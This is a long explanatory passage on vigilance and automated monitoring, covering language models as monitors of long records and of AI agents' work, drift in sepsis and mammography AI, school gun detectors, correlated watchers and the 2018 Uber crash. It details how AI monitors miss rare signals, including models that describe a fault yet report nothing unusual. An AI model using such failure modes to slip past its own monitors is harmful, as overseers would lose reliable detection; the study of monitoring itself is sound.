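OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. In March, the best score that *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) found at a million tokens was 76 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. After the September release, the programmer Simon Willison said that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting problem with long contexts. For this kind of search, the decline with length has almost disappeared.

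Performance still falls with length when the model has to combine many entries. GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between points and asks the model to follow them. Agentpedia reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when it had to trace a path outwards step by step. It scored 97.5 at a million when it only had to find which points led directly to a given one. The record was equally long in both million-token tests, so the difference came from the task.

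Both tests differ from a vigil because the question tells the model what to look for. The answer is also always there, so prevalence is 100 percent and a false alarm is impossible. A monitor has to decide without prompting whether to report anything from a record that usually contains nothing worth reporting.

*OpenClawBench* (2026) is nearer to that situation. It tested how well models pick out anomalous records of work by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), and 14.8 percent of the records were anomalous. GPT-5.4 found about 81 percent of the anomalous records but flagged 41.6 percent of all records. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, found the same share and flagged only 18.2 percent. These figures imply false-alarm rates of about 35 percent for GPT-5.4 and 7 percent for the trained model, and d′ values of about 1.3 and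 2.3, so the trained model was more sensitive, not just stricter about what it flagged.

That result is for GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, and it doesn't show whether detection changes with time on watch. An experimenter could test this directly by planting known signals throughout a long stream, as Pigeau and colleagues did for the NORAD operators, and comparing hits and false alarms early and late. So far, tests of leading models have varied the length of the text but have not tracked detection through a continuous watch.

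### Testing models with rare failures

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, took a hypothesis directly from vigilance research. Mao expected a model to explain faults at greater length as they became rarer and more surprising, until they were so rare that they blended into the routine and the response collapsed. Three small models repeated a simple request to another program, which failed at a set rate between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10,000. Mao measured the length of the models' explanations and their stated confidence.

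When the models had to explain each failure immediately, the explanations grew to an average of 28 words at a failure rate of one in 20, then settled at 17 to 19 words at the three rarest rates, without collapsing. The rise is doubtful because the curve was not statistically distinguishable from a flat line.

The experiment could easily have produced a false collapse. Each run had at most 50 trials, and at a failure rate of one in 1,000, a run of that length has a 95 percent chance of containing no failures. All 90 runs at the three rarest rates had none. Mao noticed this and repeated those runs with one guaranteed failure in each, after a mostly prewritten history of successes.

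Mao varied how rare failures were, not how long the models had been working, so the hypothesis is closer to the low-prevalence effect than to the decrement. Explanation length is also a poor measure of detection, and what the models wrote was more useful. The explanations often described the fault correctly, for example as an invalid checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data), but then stated that nothing unusual had happened. A monitor that does this fails to raise the alarm even though the evidence is in its own output. When Mao told the models that a failure had just occurred and asked for an immediate explanation, all three called it abnormal every time.

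One model, Llama 3.1 8B, did change over a session. It repeatedly gave confidence ratings that nobody had requested, and in several runs they fell from 100 to 90 to 80 and eventually to zero. In other runs they stayed at 100. The fall did not appear when the runs were repeated with prewritten text in place of most of the model's replies. This suggests that the model was continuing a pattern in its earlier output rather than responding to a growing number of faults.

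### Starting afresh with each item

If earlier text causes the problem, an operator can remove it by sending each item to the model in a new context that holds only the instructions and that item. The model then works like the program that checks one bag at a time, and it treats the thousandth item the same way as the first. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items.

Giving each item its own prompt takes more computation, because the model has to process the instructions again each time. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 100 items of 200 tokens, a single prompt contains 22,000 tokens and 100 separate ones contain 220,000. Xie and Alanwar point out that a system can avoid most of the extra computation by storing the processed instructions and reusing them, which is called prefix caching.

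Resetting the context occasionally is a compromise, rather like a break. *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration system that rebuilt the context every 50 tokens from the original prompt and the most recent text. The Fatigue Index fell from 0.36 to 0.34, but the published comparison covers only one question. More attention to the prompt also lowers the index, and a reset is bound to increase that attention, so the drop may not mean better answers.

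The bigger drawback of a fresh context is that no single item may be enough to reveal the problem. GAO explains that a single radar plot gives only an object's position, while a series of plots, called a track, also gives its speed and direction. A Patriot computer that forgot every plot would not have accumulated a clock error, but it could not have predicted where a Scud would be next.

A monitor that judges each item alone can miss many more signals than one that adds up the evidence, even when every item carries some. Suppose a worn pump makes each of its 16 daily readings slightly abnormal, with a d′ of 0.5 per reading. If the errors in the readings are independent, a monitor that adds up the readings has a d′ of 0.5 × √16, or 2. If both monitors raise a false alarm about a healthy pump on one day in 100, the monitor that adds up the readings catches the worn pump on about 37 percent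 of days, while the monitor that raises the alarm when any single reading looks bad enough catches it on about 5 percent.

Developers therefore try to keep only the useful part of the record. Some systems replace a long record with a summary when the context window fills up, but OpenAI notes that each round of summarizing can lose details, such as why an earlier repair failed. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search the earlier ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes.

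Notes also carry information from earlier checks into later ones. If a model wrongly records that an unusual connection is part of routine maintenance, later checks that rely on the note may repeat the mistake. Starting a fresh context will not correct this if the note is included in it. An operator can guard against such errors by also having each item judged without the notes and looking closely at any item where the two verdicts differ.

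## What does a machine monitor miss when conditions or threats change?

A program that starts afresh with each item treats the thousandth like the first, but its alarms can still become less accurate over months or years as its inputs, or what they mean, change. Engineers call such a change drift. A restart removed the Patriot's clock error, which had grown inside the computer, but it doesn't correct drift, because the change is in the patients, the bags or the equipment that supplies the images.

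A monitor may also encounter a novel signal, a kind of target that was not in its training data. Drift often changes how many alarms the staff receive, so they have some chance of noticing it, but a novel signal may produce no alarm at all.

### What can change

Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, a hospital might buy new X-ray equipment that gives every image slightly different contrast. The patients are no healthier or sicker than before, but the program's threshold suited the old images and may not suit the new ones.

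Signals can become more or less common without any change in how well the machine classifies each item. Suppose a monitor reports 80 percent of signals and 5 percent of harmless events, and signals then become ten times rarer. The table shows the effect on 10,000 items.

| Prevalence | Signals | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 3 |
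| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 499 | 31 |

In symbols,

false alarms per true alarm = (F / H) × (1 − p) / p

where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the prevalence. Sensitivity and criterion are the same in both rows, yet the person who answers the alarms now finds one real signal in 32 instead of one in four. The total number of alarms has also fallen, from 650 to 515, so a manager who counts only alarms might think that things had improved.

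The hardest change to correct is a change in what the inputs mean. In 2019, a hospital patient with a fever and fast breathing might well have had a bacterial infection. In April 2020, the same readings often meant COVID-19. A program that had learned the old connection would keep treating them as signs of a bacterial infection.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

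Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If the two bell curves of signal detection theory have equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.35. When University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients from 2018 and 2019, they got an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. That is a d′ of about 0.5. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan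 doctors thought*, from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which supported the work. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Most of this gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers counted different things as sepsis, not because the model had drifted. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the evaluation, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so part of its apparent skill may have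 come from detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, and alerts of that kind mostly give staff information they already have. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two Houston emergency departments the model caught 14.7 percent of cases within six hours, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### The first weeks of the pandemic

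Hospitals experienced real drift in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 patients began to arrive. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The number of hospital patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April.

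Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which would raise the share of patients with alerts even if the model worked perfectly. But if the hospitals had only lost patients who would never have set off an alert, the count would have stayed at 953 a day and the share would have reached only 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients whose readings were of a kind the hospitals had not seen before, or had seen in smaller numbers.

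Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of patients admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave went into intensive care or died, so many alerts may have identified people in real danger. Even then, the hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and it did not necessarily suit a viral one. Switching off the alerts spared the nurses but also removed any correct warnings.

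### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems while the old version ran unseen in the background. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the old version's share.

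The differences between hospitals matter as much as the improvement. To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's threshold, although both had tuned the model to their own records. The four sites also left out patients whose sepsis appeared in the first hour, before they had a blood count, because Epic considers scores at that stage unreliable. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, so its alerts caught 60 percent of the other 70 percent, or about 42 percent of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may not have needed an alert, because the definition counts people as septic only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics.

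Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the results depend on that definition. They ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 and checked the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, there were 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases, and the AUC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the best-balanced threshold caught 82 percent of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct.

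These figures count each patient once, by the highest score before sepsis began. Nurses and doctors receive a stream of scores, most of them for patients who will not develop sepsis soon. In Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new version's AUC was 0.86 when calculated by patient and 0.62 when calculated by individual prediction. The share of alerts that were right also fell, from 14.5 to 4 percent, with the switch to counting predictions.

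The new version is clearly better than the old one, and Epic's latest figures for it hold up well in outside tests, which is not typical of the company's products. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models scored lower in real hospitals than the company had reported, and that their scores varied widely from one hospital to another. Most of these models were older ones that do not train on local patients.

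### A software upgrade that tripled the alarms

The clearest examples of drift come from breast screening, because the patients changed very little. Researchers ran a commercial program called Mia on past mammograms of 55,916 women from Grampian, in north-east Scotland. The program gives each set of images a score from 0 to 1 and recommends a recall if the score is above a threshold. At the threshold its maker chose in advance, it would have recalled 48 percent of the women, compared with the 5 percent recalled by human readers.

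The maker then calculated a new threshold from some of the local images. This worked for a while, but then the program's recall rate on each mammography machine suddenly jumped. It had been recalling between 8 and 13 percent of women a month, and afterwards it recalled between 24 and 39 percent. The program had not changed. Using technical data attached to the images, the researchers traced the jumps to software upgrades on four of the hospital's machines. The upgrades happened on different dates, and the recall rate on each machine rose when its software changed. Human readers recalled about the same share of women before and after.

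The upgrades came at different times, so something that affected all the women at once, such as the season, cannot explain the jumps. With separate thresholds for the old and new software, the program's recall rate fell to 13 percent, and it still found 91 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 86 percent for the first human reader.

In signal detection terms, people on a long watch change their threshold for the same evidence, whereas the upgrade changed the scores that the program compares with a fixed threshold. An upward shift of about three-quarters of a standard deviation in healthy women's scores is enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 10 to 30 percent. If the scores of women with cancer rise by the same amount, d′ does not change and a new threshold fully corrects the problem. If only the healthy women's scores rise, the two groups are harder to separate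 and no threshold can restore the old performance, so the program needs retraining.

Google's breast-screening software had a similar problem in England. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that the software recalled 6.3 percent of women imaged on one type of machine and 10.9 percent of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer. The two groups of women may have differed, so this comparison is weaker than the Scottish one.

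The researchers then connected the program to two screening services in London in the winter of 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds with images from about 2016. Within two weeks it was recalling 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. Its AUC for cancers that screening detected was still 0.98, so it ranked the images as well as before and only the threshold was wrong. Nobody yet knew which of the women had cancer, so the researchers adjusted the threshold using the recall rate alone, aiming for no more than two percentage points above the human reader. This lowered the rate to 6.7 percent at one service, within the target, but only to 10 percent at the other, more than five points above its human reader.

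This could happen in many other places. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found many different software versions and settings across 498 machines in the UK. The audit did not test any AI program, so it does not show how many of those differences would change an alarm rate.

### Why drift goes unnoticed

As at an airport checkpoint, staff soon learn about false alarms, but they learn about a miss only if harm appears later and someone traces it to its cause. Nurses at Michigan complained when the sepsis alerts multiplied, but they would have had little reason to complain if the pandemic had halved the number of alerts. In British breast screening, a woman whose cancer the program missed may not find out until her next appointment three years later.

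When signals are rare, a drop in the hit rate also takes longer to detect. Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 women a month, eight of them with cancer, and that the program's hit rate falls from 90 to 70 percent. The expected number of misses rises from 0.8 to 2.4 a month, but chance alone could produce the same change. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring the hit rate to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They put this at 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the 8 cancers per 1,000 women in their own data, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

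Treatment can distort the results too. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that clinicians act on an alert in order to prevent what it predicts. If an early sepsis alert leads to antibiotics and the patient recovers, the record shows an alert and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. A useful model can therefore seem to get worse as staff get better at responding to it. An alert may also look right when it was wrong, because it can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that help to classify a patient as septic. Wong and colleagues considered this risk and found that the share of patients with sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived, which is reassuring but does not rule it out.

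Many hospitals do not look for drift. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that most AI tools in clinical use never get a systematic second evaluation. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9 percent of health AI products approved by the US regulator came with a plan for checking them after release.

### Finding and correcting it

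The quickest check is for an operator to track the number of alarms, the average score and the properties of the inputs, such as the software version that produced each image, and investigate any sudden change. This requires no outcome data, and it is how the researchers found the problems in Grampian and London. Comparing the program with human readers on the same items also helps, because if only the program's alarms rise, the cause is probably the program or the equipment.

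Staff cannot tell from the number of alarms whether the alarms are right. In April 2020 a hospital could have raised its sepsis threshold until 9 percent of patients set off an alert, as before, but some of the alerts that disappeared might have been for patients who were dying. Resetting a threshold by the alarm rate is safe only if prevalence has stayed about the same. In London prevalence had probably changed, because cancer was more common among the women in the weeks after the adjustment than in the weeks before.

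Accuracy therefore has to be checked while a model is in use. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes comparing every prediction with its outcome once that is known, a method economic forecasters already use. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUC for each week of their study and found no drift between March and August 2024. Those five and a half months were calm, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform in an epidemic.

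Some organisations decide in advance when to recheck a model. An example in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, calls for a review every quarter and a full new test if prevalence shifts by more than 10 percent or the AUC falls below 0.72. A quarterly review would have been too slow for the pandemic, when daily alerts rose by 43 percent in six weeks. The AUC rule would also have missed the change in London, where the AUC stayed at 0.98 while the program recalled more than twice as many women as the human readers. The plan includes a review of calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, which might have caught the London error, but could have taken up to three months to do so. An operator needs a limit on the alarm rate as well as on the AUC.

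### A target the machine has never met

A program can also fail on the first day, on familiar equipment, if the target is new to it. This is because of the way many classifiers turn evidence into confidence. A classifier that sorts objects into fixed categories gives each category a score s, then uses the softmax formula to turn the scores into shares. Its confidence in a category is e^s for that category divided by the sum of e^s over all the categories.

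Suppose that a program for baggage images knows only three categories and gives them the scores below.

| | Bottle | Laptop | Knife | Confidence in "bottle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bottle | 8 | 5 | 3 | 95% |
| An unfamiliar object | 2 | −1 | −3 | 95% |

The bottle matches its category strongly, and the unfamiliar object matches nothing well. The confidence is the same in both rows because the formula uses only the differences between the scores and ignores how high they are. The program has no "none of these" category unless the designer adds one, and it would have to learn that category from examples, which can't include things nobody has thought of.

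A detector that can only choose between two answers can also be overconfident about items unlike any in its training data. Suppose one measurement is usually about 2 for harmless items and 6 for weapons, and the program learned to draw the line at 4. Its confidence grows with an item's distance from the line. If it calculates the odds of a weapon as e^(2(x − 4)), where x is the measurement, it gives an ordinary harmless item a 1.8 percent chance of being a weapon. It gives a new kind of weapon that measures 0 only a 0.03 percent chance, so it passes that weapon with more confidence than ordinary luggage, although nothing in its training data measured 0.

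Real classifiers use thousands of measurements and do not always perform so badly. A new type of knife may be similar enough to familiar knives for the program to catch it. People often miss very rare items too, but someone who doesn't recognise an object can say so and open the bag.

### Looking for anything unusual

An anomaly detector learns what harmless items look like and raises an alarm for anything far enough from them. It needs no examples of the threat, so it can catch a new kind of signal if that signal looks unusual in some way the detector measures. It will still miss a dangerous item that resembles harmless ones.

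The cost is false alarms, because most unusual things are harmless. Suppose that a detector raises an alarm whenever a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average. For one measurement that follows a bell curve, this happens with 0.27 percent of harmless items. If the detector checks 100 independent measurements, at least one will be out of range for

1 − 0.9973^100 = 24 percent

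of harmless items. To bring the total down to 1 percent, the operator has to widen the limit to about 3.9 standard deviations. Now suppose that a novel signal shifts one of the measurements by 3.5 standard deviations. The old limit would catch it about 69 percent of the time through that measurement, and the new one only 35 percent. Checking more measurements gives the detector more chances of noticing something new, but makes each one less sensitive if false alarms are to stay affordable.

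Anomaly detectors are also especially vulnerable to drift. After a scanner upgrade like the one in Grampian, every image is unusual compared with the old ones, so the detector cannot distinguish the effects of a new threat from those of the upgrade. If an operator retrains it on recent images to stop the alarms, it may treat a threat already in those images as normal.

Operators can run a classifier that looks for known threats alongside an anomaly detector that looks for unusual items. If the classifier raises false alarms on 5 percent of harmless items and the anomaly detector on 1 percent, together they raise them on up to 6 percent. Whether the anomaly detector is worth the added false alarms depends on how often new threats arrive, which nobody can measure in advance.

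### Gun detectors in schools

AI weapon detectors show how hard it is to judge a monitor when real signals are extremely rare. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches ordinary security camera footage for visible guns. Its staff review any detection above a set threshold before passing it to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The company says more than 600 American schools have used the software. Baltimore County, Maryland, had connected more than 7,000 cameras in its 165 schools by the spring of 2024.

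On 20 October 2025 the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in that county. Armed police handcuffed and searched four teenagers and found no gun. One of them had been eating Doritos, and the program had mistaken the bag for a weapon. The students sued in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that the students allege in their complaint that the program's confidence was 90 percent and that the company's reviewers also missed the mistake. *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, adds that officials had cancelled the alert but the police went ahead. No court has yet tested these claims.

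When the program reports 90 percent confidence that an image from a school shows a gun, the real chance is much lower. Suppose that half the images in the program's tests showed guns, and that it was right nine times in ten when it reported 90 percent confidence. A 90 percent score then multiplies the odds of a gun by nine. If only one in 10,000 similar images from a school shows a gun, the score raises the odds to about one in 1,100. This is the effect of low prevalence again, and it would occur even if the program were excellent at recognizing guns.

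The number of judgements adds to the false alarms. If the software examined one image a second from each of 7,000 cameras for eight hours, it would make about 200 million judgements a day. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million would produce two false alarms a day, or about 360 in a school year. Real systems do better or worse depending on how they combine successive images, but most alarms would be false unless there were many real guns to detect.

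The same company's software made the opposite error in Nashville in January 2025, when it did not flag the pistol of a student who opened fire at Antioch High School. The school system had paid more than a million dollars for the software. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reports in *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen* that an injured survivor is suing the company, arguing that it knew, or should have known, how much the software's performance depended on conditions at the scene.

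The software is designed to detect pistols, so it probably missed this one because of the conditions, not because the threat was new. Even a good classifier cannot recognise a gun if the camera does not supply a usable picture of it. Testing such a system with clear pictures of guns shows a school how well it classifies them, but not what share of real guns the school's cameras would show clearly.

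In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies, which makes walk-through scanners for schools, hospitals and stadiums, of claiming without good evidence that its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The commission said the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a school stabbing. Evolv agreed to a settlement that barred it from making such claims without support and let some schools cancel their contracts.

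*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), a trade-press article, mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. This is evidence that the technology can work, but we can't calculate a hit rate without knowing how many guns the system missed. The lawsuits don't show how often it fails either, because people sue over the worst cases. An independent tester could plant safe replica guns under ordinary conditions, as airports do in covert tests, and publish the hit rate and the number of false alarms per school per year.

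### Two watchers with the same blind spot

A common safeguard against misses is a second watcher. If two watchers each miss 10 percent of signals and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same signal only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Two copies of one program that always give the same answer miss the same 10 percent, so the second copy adds nothing. Most pairs are somewhere between. If each watcher misses a share m of the signals, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

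share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Signals that both watchers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.2 between two watchers' misses nearly triples the share of signals that both miss, compared with independent watchers. A second watcher catches some signals the first misses, but it also adds false alarms if either one can raise the alarm. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, two independent watchers raise an alarm on nearly 10 percent of harmless items.

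In Kelly and colleagues' data from 115,973 past screenings, 2,001 women had cancer, or 17.3 per 1,000, counting those diagnosed during the next 39 months. The first human reader flagged 44 percent of these women and the program flagged 54 percent. If their misses had been unrelated, at least one of them would have flagged 74 percent, or 12.8 women per 1,000 screened. If the program had caught everything the reader caught, the pair would have found 9.3 per 1,000, the same as the program alone. In the researchers' simulation, the pair found 10.2 per 1,000.

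That is much closer to complete overlap than to independence, partly because many of the cancers were probably not visible on the first images. A second person or program looking at the same images cannot find a cancer that does not show up in them. Another X-ray angle or a different kind of scan would help more.

The program was still a better second reader than a person. A human reader and the program together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found. At four of the five screening services, the second human reader could see the first reader's decision, which tends to make people repeat each other's mistakes. The program also recommended recall more often than the first reader did (6.5 versus 5.5 percent), so some of the extra cancers it found came from a looser criterion rather than an ability to detect different signs. A panel that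 settles disagreements between readers might also have dismissed some of the 231.

Running one program twice helps only with mistakes that occur by chance. Suppose a language model misses 10 percent of signals, 8 percent because it never recognises them and 2 percent by chance. A second run would catch nearly all of the chance misses, reducing the total to about 8 percent. Further runs would add almost nothing.

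When 600 schools across a country use the same program, they all share its blind spots, whereas a weakness in one guard's training affects only one school. Someone who finds a blind spot at one school knows it exists at the others. Buying a second program from another company may help less than expected, because both companies may have trained on the same public images or both programs may depend on the same cameras. A buyer can check by giving both programs the same known signals and counting how many they both miss.

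## What happens when people must watch the machine?

The usual safeguard against machine failures, such as the false alarms after the scanner upgrades in Grampian, is a person who checks the machine. But that person must then keep watch, with the machine's mistakes as the signals and its correct decisions as the harmless events, so every improvement in the machine makes the signals rarer. If a program makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and a person checks 200 decisions a day, a mistake comes up about once in five working days. If the program becomes ten times better, that falls to about once in ten weeks.

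People who rely on an automatic system often check it less well, which researchers call automation complacency. A related problem, automation bias, is accepting a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, which can happen even when the person has looked at that evidence.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These usually include noticing when the automation fails and taking over.

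Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even an attentive operator may have no good way to check the machine. A computer can weigh more information than a person, and faster, so the operator cannot follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor check on it.

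Taking over from the machine is even harder than watching it. Manual skills and knowledge of how the process behaves both fade without practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how it was behaving, but a person called to a sudden failure has no time for this. The process is also probably behaving abnormally by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, which later generations would not have done.

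The half-hour limit is too strict. Average detection in Teichner's studies fell by only about ten percentage points, and baggage screeners' performance declined in longer sessions only when they were busy. The rest of the argument does not depend on the limit, because an operator who stays alert for eight hours can still lose the skill needed to take over from the machine.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

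Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

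For one group, the share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low. For the other, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed. Overall, that group caught about a third of them, compared with about four-fifths in the other group.

Constant reliability made people complacent even when it was low. One explanation is that they settled on a fixed amount of checking once the routine seemed predictable, whereas changes in the machine's reliability gave them a reason to keep checking.

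When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This separates complacency from the vigilance decrement, which appears in people who have nothing to do but watch. Participants in the simulator chose how to divide their attention among three jobs, and it may have been reasonable to pay less attention to the automated one. The routine also failed often enough for the researchers to compare groups within two hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people monitor a machine that fails once a month.

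### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

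The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The table shows what happened next. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Car's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has been looking down for less than half a second |
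| 5.2 | Lidar classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; system identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
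| 0.2 | Alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The system had tracked her almost continuously without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. Starting afresh with each item is a weakness in a monitor when, as here, the task depends on a series of positions. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

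Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking violently for false alarms. During that second the operator was supposed to recognise the danger and act, but the system gave no warning that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually. Based on the braking police measured at the site, one second of full braking would have slowed the car by about 20 mph.

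Bainbridge had written that when a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Uber's design left the decision to a person when that person had the least time to make it.

### Where the operator was looking

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Phone and streaming records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no such activity.

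An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB found that the operator had a clear view of the woman and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency.

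The crash is poor evidence of a vigilance decrement. The operator's longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came about a quarter of an hour into the drive, on the same stretch of road as the crash, so she was already inattentive early on rather than becoming so over a long watch. Investigators also ruled out fatigue.

Whether the case is good evidence of complacency depends on how one sees the operator's choice to stream a show. The NTSB called her distraction deliberate and also "a typical effect of automation complacency". An ordinary driver who watched television for half an hour would probably soon have crashed or drifted out of the lane. But she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the car's driving gave her little immediate reason to stop watching. Drody and colleagues found that students also turned increasingly to an available video, though with much less at stake.

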